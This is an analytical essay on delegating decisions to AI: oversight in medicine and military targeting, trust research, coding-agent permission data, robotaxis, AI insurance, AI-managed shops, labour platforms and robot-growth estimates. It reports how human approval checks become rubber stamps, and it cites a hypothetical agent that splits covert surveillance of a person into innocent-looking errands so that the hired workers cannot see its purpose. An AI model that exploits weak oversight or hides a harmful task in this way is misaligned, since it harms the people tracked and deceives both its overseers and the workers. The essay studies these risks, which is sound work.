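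If every referral to a human costs a company money, the company has a reason to tune its AI to refer fewer cases. The Utah Office of AI Policy writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases to a doctor. It also lets pharmacists send any prescription renewed by AI back to a doctor.

Most of these measures slow the process down, and none helps when the reviewer is a worse judge than the AI. In that case, people may have more influence by deciding which cases the AI handles. Since launching the pilot, Utah has removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It also now requires 250 renewals in each group of drugs, rather than 250 in total, before review is reduced. These decisions took officials far less time than checking every renewal would, but they changed what the AI could do for every later patient. They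 meet the conditions for an oversight lever better than signing each prescription does.

### Approving a thousand targets a day

Reviewers have the least time in war, where their mistakes have the worst consequences. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the US military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

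That is one target every 86 seconds. The pace alone doesn't prove that people stopped deciding, because fifty teams working around the clock would each have 72 minutes per target, and planners may have checked many targets before the war. The time each reviewer spends on a target is better evidence. In 2024, *+972 Magazine* quoted an Israeli intelligence officer who had spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender marked in Gaza. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants.

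One strike in the Iran war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The cause is still in dispute. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, and the Pentagon hadn't released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

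A human could have made the final decision under any of the reported explanations. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer who saw only the same file was unlikely to notice, however long they studied it, and needed a recent photograph. If someone gave a warning and others ignored it, the review was only advisory and needed the power to block the decision. If people relied too much on AI, it might have helped to give them more time and have them make their own judgment before seeing its output. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell which of these failures occurred or whether AI contributed.

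US policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve every strike. Governments meeting in Geneva only agreed to start drafting international rules on 21 November, after 13 years of discussion (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, 2026). Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

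The talks are about weapons that select and attack targets without a person. A system that recommends targets for an officer to approve could fall outside the new rules, depending on how the experts define autonomy. To cover such systems, the experts would have to specify what the officer must know, how much time the officer must have to decide, and what happens if the officer refuses. Without those requirements, an army could comply by having someone automatically approve every target the system recommends.

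## What makes people and insurers willing to hand decisions over?

The law lets AI make most decisions. A hospital could let an agent choose its scanners tomorrow if its board, bank and insurer were willing. People usually call that willingness trust. Whether trust changes more slowly than any other condition for handing decisions to AI, as people often assume, depends on what they mean by the word.

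### Three things called trust

Someone who trusts an AI agent may believe that it is good at the job, that it works for them rather than for somebody else, or that someone will pay if it fails. Different evidence would strengthen or weaken each belief.

| What the hospital has to believe | Evidence that should change its mind | Evidence that shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is competent | Its results on past purchases | A money-back guarantee |
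| The agent serves the hospital | Who pays the agent's maker, and what the maker trained it to achieve | A high score on a test about scanners |
| Someone will pay if it fails | A contract, the maker's finances, an insurance policy | Five years without a mistake |

An agent whose maker earns a commission from one manufacturer could have a perfect record of buying working scanners on time and still make the hospital pay more than it should. A perfect record also doesn't guarantee that anyone has set aside money to cover the agent's first failure.

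*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, cites a 1995 model in which a trustworthy party has ability, benevolence and integrity. These are qualities of the party itself, whereas assurance of payment depends on courts and bank balances. A hospital can therefore be assured of payment even when dealing with an agent it considers mediocre. That assurance helps much less when money can't repair the harm, as when a scanner injures a patient.

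### When people refuse a machine's advice

The field takes its vocabulary from two older papers. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes avoided it afterwards, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. By contrast, in *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that in other tasks people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

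Later work suggests that neither is a fixed trait. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people over two decades. On average, people responded slightly less well to AI than to the human alternative, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person's rating of the human option would be higher than another's rating of the AI about 56% of the time. The gap had nearly vanished in the most recent years and was smaller in more realistic experiments. It was larger for robots than for software, and larger in transport and public safety than in business.

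People may still say they view AI advice more favourably than their choices suggest. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separated people judging advice from people deciding whether to follow it, and reports that the second group strongly preferred human advice.

People also learn slowly from an AI's results. In the experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate. But when they saw new evidence, they changed that belief only about half as much as they should have under the rules of probability. Evidence that should have raised someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy from 60% to 80% would have raised it to about 70%.

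Some people want to make decisions themselves, whether the alternative is a human or an AI, so better evidence of competence doesn't remove every objection. Irlenbusch describes experiments by Ivanova-Stenzel in which participants underused both human and AI agents, even when the agents were demonstrably better than they were. Feedback on performance increased their reliance on AI but rarely eliminated their wish for control.

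Evidence about whose side a decision-maker is on can matter more to people than its skill. Avery and colleagues ran a field experiment on technology recruitment, also covered in Irlenbusch's survey. Telling candidates that AI would assess them raised the share of women who completed their applications by about 30 percentage points relative to men. This is probably because the women expected a human recruiter to be biased, so the AI only had to seem fairer.

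Some delegation involves no trust. Hüholt and Szech found that people delegated moral choices that had real consequences for charity more often to an AI than to another person, apparently to shift the responsibility. A manager may likewise be glad to let an agent choose which staff to dismiss, even if they think it chooses badly.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent survey of what people would hand over to AI. It showed 289 American adults nine tasks each, from a set of 45, and asked how much of each task an AI should do if it could do all of it. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), travel averaged 2.40 and mental health 1.51. People chose the entire task 15% of the time and none of it 16% of the time. Each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half a point more delegation.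 Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once the analysis accounted for the other factors.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. Their own count offers limited support for that, because only 8.8% of usable answers about how the AI should do the task explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. Other participants may have taken that right for granted. Wheeler and colleagues also asked whether the AI would serve its provider's business goals instead of the user, but they left the answers out of their main analysis, so we can't tell from it how much that suspicion holds people back. All the participants had used AI before, and most liked it.

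### What programmers let an agent do

Surveys record intentions, but Anthropic has published data on how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code used to ask permission before each action unless users changed the settings to approve everything automatically.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let all of the agent's actions through in about 20% of their sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions or more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) attributes the rise to steadily growing trust, but adds that some users may just have been changing a cautious default to suit themselves. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so the comparison probably overstates how much any one person changed.

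The longest uninterrupted runs nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They lengthened smoothly, without a jump when Anthropic released a better model, which suggests that users were not responding quickly to reliability. The smooth increase could reflect habit, but it would also fit slow learning by people who update their beliefs half as fast as they should.

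Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have watched more carefully, but the change of settings could also explain the difference, since someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt.

The best evidence that people approve requests out of habit is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, so they were evidently willing to refuse when asked what they wanted. Anthropic then paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

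The planted commands became no safer during a session, so reliability can't justify the fall from 17% to 5%. The dozens of harmless requests the testers had just answered may still have caused the habit. Testers working on someone else's code probably cared less than they would about their own, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly. Even so, the fall is hard to explain by indifference alone, since the testers had no more at stake at the start.

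These figures suggest that the approval step takes a lot of effort for little protection. Suppose a programmer answers 100 requests a day and one in a thousand is dangerous. A dangerous request then arrives about every ten working days. If the programmer catches 13.6% of them, they stop one about every 74 working days, after answering some 7,400 requests.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began replacing individual approvals with an automated check, by default, for new sessions on its individual and team plans. After that, the share of work that goes ahead without a person's approval was no longer a good measure of trust, because a user now delegates by doing nothing. To tell whether users delegate because the agent is reliable or out of habit, somebody would have to compare how much freedom each user gives the agent with how often it makes mistakes in that user's projects. Anthropic hasn't published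 that comparison.

### How driverless taxis got permission

A programmer can give an agent more freedom with a keystroke, but a taxi company has to satisfy its passengers, several regulators and everyone else on the road before it can remove the driver. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 with people behind the wheel, and it opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020.

California required Waymo to earn permission in steps. The state has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering a commercial service, and a second agency decides when a company may carry paying passengers. Waymo (2023) reported that by February 2023 its cars had driven a million miles with no one at the wheel and had been in two collisions of the kind drivers normally report to the police. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo grew from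 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025.

Waymo now gives about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counts 14 cities with a public service. Waymo also opens each city in stages. In San Diego and Tampa, it first admitted people from a waiting list, then opened to everyone on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

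Waymo's own analysis reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, or roughly 185 instead of 1,026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

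Waymo's apparent safety advantage over human drivers could still partly reflect how the researchers counted crashes. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The count also depends on how a collision is defined. California's regulator includes any contact, however minor, and by that measure Waymo had 6.0 collisions per million miles last summer. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) also reports a less favourable result in Austin.

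Evidence about deaths builds up much more slowly. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving car company would need about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars have a lower death rate. Waymo's first million miles could therefore show almost nothing about fatal crashes.

Waymo's remote staff still help the cars, and did so 161,824 times in California between July and September, about four times per 100 rides. If each case took five minutes, an average of six people would have been busy at any moment. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, gives Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles. Waymo would need more than six people on shift because problems come in clusters, but far fewer than one per car.

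The collapse of the robotaxi company Cruise shows that a good driving record isn't enough to keep people's trust. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials said the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Besides doubts about the car's competence, the episode raised doubts about the company's honesty, which more safe miles couldn't resolve.

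### What an insurer needs to know

Waymo has a wealthy parent that can pay for its crashes, but a small company selling AI purchasing agents doesn't, so its customers may want it to be insured. If an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, the expected loss is $10,000, and an insurer might charge $15,000 to cover its costs and leave a margin. If the insurer can't tell whether the chance is 0.1% or 5%, the expected loss could be anything from $1,000 to $50,000, and the insurer will charge a price near the top of that range or refuse to cover the agent.

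Some insurers have prepared to refuse cover for AI risks. Since January 2026, standard policy wording from Verisk, a company that drafts forms for American insurers, has let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission to exclude AI risks. Berkley's exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI, so a hospital might not regain its cover by having a director sign off on the agent's decisions.

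Others have begun selling AI cover. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which started the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. Both companies measure an AI's competence before pricing the remaining risk.

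### Why many AI companies could fail together

Insurance works because most customers don't have a disaster in the same year. In a paper that Legal Theory Blog featured in November 2026, Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI companies running on the same model break this condition, because one defect can cause harm through all of them at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 such companies, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a $1 million loss.

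| | Companies fail independently | One shared defect makes all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a year with no losses | 0.004% | 99% |
| Money needed to cover losses in 99.5% of years | About $19 million | $1 billion |

The expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs about fifty times as much money in reserve. It would also learn very little from experience, since 99 years in 100 would pass without a loss.

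European insurance rules use that 99.5% standard, and Zucca points out that it can exclude the rarest shared failures. If the shared defect had a 0.4% chance a year instead of 1%, an insurer could meet the standard without setting aside any money for it. The expected loss would be $4 million a year, but nobody would save any capital by preventing it.

Capital requirements for each company are also easy to avoid, because a new AI company costs almost nothing to create. If an owner puts 100 agents into one company with $20 million, a victim of any one agent can collect up to $20 million. If the owner splits them among 100 companies with $200,000 each, the total capital is the same, but the victim can normally collect only $200,000.

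Zucca would add up liability across all companies under the same control, make model developers pay for harm caused by their models' defects, and require developers to hold capital to cover that harm. This would give developers, who can fix the defects, a reason to do so, but it could make a developer responsible for enormous losses. Developers might respond by forbidding risky uses, which would slow delegation further.

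The shared-failure argument applies even if AI has no legal personhood, since a thousand ordinary hospitals using one purchasing agent would pose the same problem. But the hospitals would probably fail together less completely than the argument implies, because they give an agent different limits and tasks, and a developer can correct a known defect everywhere at once. Insurers already cover hurricanes, which strike thousands of homes together, by capping payments and passing some of the risk to investors. A century of storm records helps them set the price, but they have no comparable record for AI.

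### Is trust the slowest thing to change?

Programmers' behaviour is strong evidence that trust can change quickly. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025. One software company that ordered its engineers to double their output had relaxed human review within a year. People made both changes without waiting for a long safety record.

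Driverless taxis took far longer, but engineering, permits and the slow accumulation of crash data caused much more of the delay than passengers' reluctance did. The public had no driverless service to trust for the first eleven years, and tens of thousands of people had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before Waymo let them ride.

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) propose in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* that agents should earn autonomy in stages, as driverless cars did, starting as assistants and ending with people supervising only policy. They expect agents to move through the stages faster than cars because digital work gives quicker feedback and carries less physical risk. That is plausible for code, where a test can fail within a minute, but less so for a ten-year investment. The record so far also suggests that many users will skip stages if nobody stops them.

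How quickly people hand decisions over to AI seems to depend on who bears the loss. A programmer who stops reading an AI's permission requests mostly risks their own project, so nobody else has to agree. An insurer covering a thousand hospitals has to worry about a failure that might happen once in 250 years, in a model that its developer will replace within months.

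## Does AI still need human hands?

Even if a hospital's board, bank and insurer all agree to let an agent choose a scanner, people still have to lift it in, bolt it down and connect it. The installers also use judgment. An experienced installer who notices a crack in the floor, for example, stops and calls an engineer. If an agent watches through the installer's camera and gives instructions for each bolt, most of that judgment moves to the agent, but the hospital still needs the installer to do the physical work.

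### A shop with human staff and an AI manager

An agent called Luna already manages Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with human workers. The shop grew out of a vending machine that the start-up Andon Labs put in Anthropic's office (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Andon Labs now has agents running shops and cafés with no human "decision-makers". When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the résumés, interviewed people by phone and made offers. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay.

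The staff can do very little when the AI agent isn't working. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes two doctors who tried to buy something from the shop in June, while the agent, Luna, was offline. The employee in the shop was capable of serving them but had to wait for Luna, because nobody had authorised the sale. The doctors spent about two weeks exchanging emails to buy two mugs, which arrived broken.

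Luna is also a poor manager. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. When a worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna spent months giving warnings and arranging extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and people at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The shop hasn't made a profit. Andon Labs' co-founder, Lukas Petersson, guesses that AI could replace people at a company like Walmart in two years and in health care in five. Luna's record gives little support for those dates, but it shows that a business can have an AI manage people who do the physical work, even before the AI can manage well.

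### How easily can an agent hire someone?

An agent that needs human hands for only an hour can try RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how it works. A developer connects an agent to the site, and the agent searches for people by location, skill and price. It can message one of them or post an advertisement. The site holds the payment while the person does the job and sends proof, such as a photograph tagged with the time and place. The agent checks the proof and releases the money.

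Early advertisements offered $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington and $75 an hour to deliver cannabis-extract sweets, according to Semafor. In a more practical case, an agent helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid a person to bring more.

Far more people signed up than found work.

| 2026 | Registered people | Work on offer | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|
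| Mid to late February | 539,000 | 303 advertisements with 12,049 places | 295 places filled |
| March | More than 590,000 | About 11,300 "bounties" | More than 5,500 jobs, according to a co-founder |
| July | More than 776,000 | No figure | No figure |
| December | More than 787,000 | No figure | No figure |

The February figures come from Mehta and Deshkumar's *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). They downloaded every publicly visible advertisement on 20 February and found only 303, although the homepage claimed 12,049 bounties that day. The 303 advertisements had room for 12,049 workers in total, because one advertisement could ask hundreds of people to do the same small task on social media. Reports of more than 11,000 job ads were therefore probably based on the number of places for workers.

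The 303 advertisements had attracted 50,953 applications, about 173 for every place filled. The people or agents who posted them had marked 37 as completed, but 35 of those listed no hired worker. The co-founder's later figure of 5,500 jobs may be right, since Mehta and Deshkumar couldn't see advertisements that the site had removed. Even so, it amounts to less than one job per hundred registered people. In early December, RentAHuman advertised its 787,000 profiles on its homepage but gave no total for completed jobs.

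Revenue is also weak evidence of demand. One founder's profile on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page reports $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks. But Becher notes that the site sells verified accounts for $9.99 a month, so about 2,000 hopeful workers could have generated all of that revenue even if no agent hired anyone.

Many people were willing to do tasks for AI agents, but matching them to tasks seems to have been harder than finding them. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* summarises how a WIRED reporter offered to work for $5 an hour and made no money in two days. Futurism's *Meat Space* reports that a $40 request to collect a package from a San Francisco post office drew 30 applications, yet nobody had done it two days later.

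Agents may need human hands more often than the site's low demand suggests, because they can hire people elsewhere. An agent that wants a parcel moved can order an ordinary courier, and the hospital's agent would call the crane company that the hospital always uses. Mehta and Deshkumar also found that two-thirds of the advertisements came through the web page designed for people, so agents may have accounted for only part of the site's demand. RentAHuman is better evidence about supply, since hundreds of thousands of people were willing to take orders from software within two weeks of being asked.

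People hired by an AI agent might also have little idea what they were helping to do. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that tracks someone's movements by paying one person to note when somebody leaves a building, another to photograph an address and a third to record which car is parked outside a house. Each errand looks harmless, and only the agent and its owner can see how they fit together. Any of the three workers could refuse, but none has enough information to see a reason to.

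### What would happen if AI directed most manual work?

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a much larger version of this arrangement in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that they call rough. They expect AI to take over mental work before physical work, because mental work offers more data to learn from and fewer practical obstacles. For a time there would be plenty of AI but too few robots, so human workers might wear cameras and microphones while AI advised each of them in real time, reorganised whole factories and coordinated large projects.

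They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains:

- Individual workers become about twice as productive. In studies of output within firms, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Firms become about three times as productive, which is roughly the gap between the top firms and the average one.
- The number of manual workers doubles as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over.

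The product is 12, which they round to 10.

The factors probably overlap. Top firms are more productive partly because they attract better workers and own better machines, so multiplying the first two gains double-counts some of the same advantage. Doubling the number of builders also won't double the number of buildings unless there is twice as much cement. If better firms doubled output and extra workers raised it only 1.5-fold, the combined gain would be sixfold instead of twelvefold, which is still very large.

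Another common objection is that the estimate is too low because it assumes a narrow spread of ability. If productivity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30% of the average, someone at the threshold of the top 1% produces 1.7 times the average. If the logarithm of productivity instead follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the distribution has a much longer tail, and someone at that threshold produces 6.2 times the average. Raising everyone to that level would add far more than Davidson and Hadshar estimate.

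The narrower spread seems more realistic for manual work. Very long tails appear mainly in elite mental work, such as research, which doesn't need AI-directed hands. Even a long tail would help only if AI could pass on whatever makes the best workers exceptional. AI can use an earpiece to tell a bricklayer where to lay the next brick, but it can't make the bricklayer stronger.

Better direction from AI would also make manual workers easier to replace. Electricians are scarce today partly because the job requires knowledge that most people lack. If an AI agent supplied most of that knowledge, a former accountant could do more of the job, so the supply of manual workers would limit AI less than the current number of electricians suggests.

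### What can robots do in late 2026?

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the number of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The average is 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66, compared with about one for every nine in South Korea, the leader (International Federation of Robotics, 2026). Outside factories, companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, most often for transport and logistics.

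The robots themselves are fairly cheap. Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* puts the record annual value of industrial robot installations at $16.7 billion, which works out to about $30,000 per robot. Preparing a robot for a particular job often costs several times as much as the robot, because engineers have to plan every movement in advance and make sure each part arrives in the right place.

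Most industrial robots repeat a programmed movement without help as long as nothing changes. Warehouse robots now handle more variety. Amazon has more than a million robots, and many find their own way around buildings where people work. In 2025 its engineers reported that a robot had put more than 500,000 items onto crowded shelves in a working warehouse at about human speed. That is good evidence that a robot can do one well-defined task in a building that Amazon controls.

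The evidence on less orderly work consists mostly of demonstrations. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household tasks that seemed beyond current robots. Within a few months, the robotics company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with simple grippers. Holson then posted a harder set. A video of one success is evidence that a task is possible, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed or how long the robot could keep going.

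Failure rates determine how many people robots still need. Suppose a robot handles 60 objects an hour, and a person needs five minutes to sort out each failure. At a success rate of 95%, each robot takes up 15 minutes of human time an hour, so one person can look after four robots. At 99%, one person can look after 20, and at 99.9%, 200. Going from 95% to 99.9% would eliminate 98% of the remaining human work, even though the improvement might look small on video.

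Investors and regulators have become more cautious about humanoid robots. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics has shelved its stock market listing and that Chinese regulators have slowed a rush of listings by humanoid makers. Companies postpone listings for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence about what the robots can do.

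### How fast could robots build more robots?

In Davidson and Hadshar's second stage, robots replace the AI-directed workers and then build more robots, along with the factories and machines that robots need. They imagine that a network of factories would copy itself, rather than a single robot doing so, with each factory making parts or machines for the others. The speed of this loop depends on how long the network takes to double in size.

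Forethought estimates how long manufacturing would take to double in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If all of that added value went into new factories, manufacturing would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think abundant AI could make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which would reduce the estimate to a year or less.

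The second method asks how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times as much work, and excellent AI control might double that, making its work worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But a factory takes a year or two to build, and building one in weeks would cost far more, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would also do the design and management work that robot makers now pay people to do.

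*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes a broader calculation of how fast the economy could grow if it could manufacture its own workers and reinvested everything it made. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others.

| Measure | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Industrial robots, at the 9% growth of 2025 | 8 years |
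| Robots, most recent doubling (Forethought) | 6 years |
| Robots that build robots (Forethought) | About 1 year |
| Fully automated economy (Binder) | About 1 year, or under 2 with construction delays |
| The same economy, reinvesting only half its output (Binder) | 20 months |
| Electricity generation, starting from today's economy (Binder) | About 4 years, then 2 |

The agreement between Forethought and Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because both start from how productive American industry is today and both assume that AI can control robots at least as well as people control their own bodies. If the second assumption is wrong, both estimates are wrong. Davidson and Hadshar are also unsure of their figure, which they give as about a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of an appendix.

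That difference matters because the growth is supposed to accelerate. As factories make more of something, they usually learn to make it more cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first takes a year, then the first three take three years, the next three take 18 months, and within about six years the number of robots would be doubling in less than a week. If the first doubling takes three years, reaching that speed takes about 18 years. By that point the number of robots would have grown about 260,000-fold, so a shortage of energy, materials or demand might well have stopped the growth much earlier.

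The third stage relies on much smaller machines, because small things generally copy themselves faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks. But industry would also have to expand its energy supply. A factory that runs on solar panels can't keep doubling faster than its panels can produce the energy needed to make as many again, which takes about a year with today's panels. Plants also run on sunlight and double much faster, so this is a limit of present technology rather than of physics. Fast copying is possible in living things, but that gives almost no indication of when engineers, human or artificial, could build anything similar that was also useful to industry.

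### Is the body missing, or the control?

Binder argues that robot hardware isn't the bottleneck. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think. Machines already do skilled physical work when a person controls them. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots. Some amputees farm and weld with a hook made of two metal fingers. Engineers can also mount a drill directly on a machine's arm, so it doesn't need a hand to hold one.

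The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagrees about hands. He argues that human dexterity depends on touch, for which the hand has about 17,000 sensors, and that current methods of training robots hardly try to reproduce this sense. The hook is also weaker evidence than Binder suggests, because its wearer feels the cable's pull through the shoulder and has years of experience handling objects.

A good test is to have a skilled person control the robot. If the person can do the job, the body is good enough and the AI is the bottleneck. Remote operators have used humanoid robots to load dishwashers and fold laundry, though slowly and clumsily. Some of the clumsiness may come from poor controls, so the body may be capable of more than these trials show. The trials support Binder on light work, but they don't show whether the same robot could haul cable or last a year on a building site. Work done by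 feel in cramped spaces, such as reaching a connector behind a panel, will probably be among the last tasks to be automated.

Binder also expects any AI that can do every remote job to be able to run a robot, because the hardest remote jobs require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. So far, ability at mental work hasn't carried over to robotics so readily. AI systems have proved long-open mathematical conjectures while robots still struggle in unfamiliar kitchens, as Moravec's paradox would predict. Binder can reply that today's AI can't do every remote job either. The disagreement is about whether the last remote-work skills AI acquires will be the ones robots need.

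Even if AI could control robots perfectly, there wouldn't be enough of them straight away. The International Federation of Robotics forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, compared with 655,000 this year. If installations rise steadily between those years and no robot wears out, there will be about 8 million industrial robots at the end of the decade. The forecast assumes fairly ordinary demand and would be far too low if AI suddenly made robots much more useful. But building new factories would still take time, and Binder acknowledges that the machine tools needed to build robots are in short supply. The economy's total output would take several years to double for the first time.

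The cost of robots is unlikely to keep people in manual work for long. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. If it worked at a third of human speed and was out of service a third of the time, it would still pay for itself in about 27 weeks, leaving out electricity and repairs.

A few tasks might resist automation altogether. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that every worker is able and willing to do the remaining task. If only a quarter of workers were, production could grow fivefold.

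On this evidence, control seems to have been a larger obstacle than the robot's body in factories and warehouses, where companies can arrange the work to suit the machine. In old buildings, repairs and homes, the body's limits matter more. Physical work will probably slow AI for several years after AI can do most mental work, though AI-directed workers could make the delay shorter than the number of robots would suggest. RentAHuman's business also suggests a shorter delay. According to Y Combinator, it now collects data for robotics companies, and its jobs have included recording household chores to train robots.

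### Decisions that need no hands

Many important decisions require no physical work, including some that can ruin a person's life. A bank can refuse a loan, an insurer can reject a claim and an employer can cut someone's hours entirely by computer. The same is true of setting prices, trading shares, changing software and deciding which experiments get scarce computer chips. A shortage of robots doesn't slow any of these decisions.

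Other decisions have physical effects through equipment that people installed long ago. Software can already open a valve in a chemical plant, switch off part of a power grid or lock a door. People had to build and connect that equipment and still have to maintain it, but they don't take part each time it operates.

Even when an agent needs people to carry out its decision, it often needs the same people whichever option it chooses. The hospital's crew would do much the same work for either manufacturer's scanner. Once the scanner is running, at 30 patients a day, an agent could make more than 10,000 decisions a year about who gets a scan and how long they wait. The radiographers would still position every patient, in whatever order the agent chose.

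## Do these bottlenecks give humans lasting control?

Supplying something AI needs doesn't guarantee people a say in its decisions or much income. In his 1986 paper *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece explained why some owners of an essential input earn far more from it than others. The paper is about companies that invent something valuable while other companies make most of the money from it.

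### Who profits from a scarce asset

One of Teece's cases was the CT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced to American hospitals in 1973. Hospitals needed training, support and repairs for such a complicated machine, and General Electric, which already sold X-ray equipment, was better placed to provide them. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight.

Teece called things like General Electric's repair crews complementary assets. Some are generic. Dozens of hauliers could deliver a scanner, so competition keeps their prices close to the cost of the trip. Others are specialised, such as technicians who have spent years learning to repair one kind of machine. The owner of a specialised asset can demand a share of the profits because the inventor has no alternative. According to Copyright Evidence's *Teece (1986)*, ownership of these assets helps decide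 who wins and loses from an innovation, and a well-placed imitator can beat the inventor.

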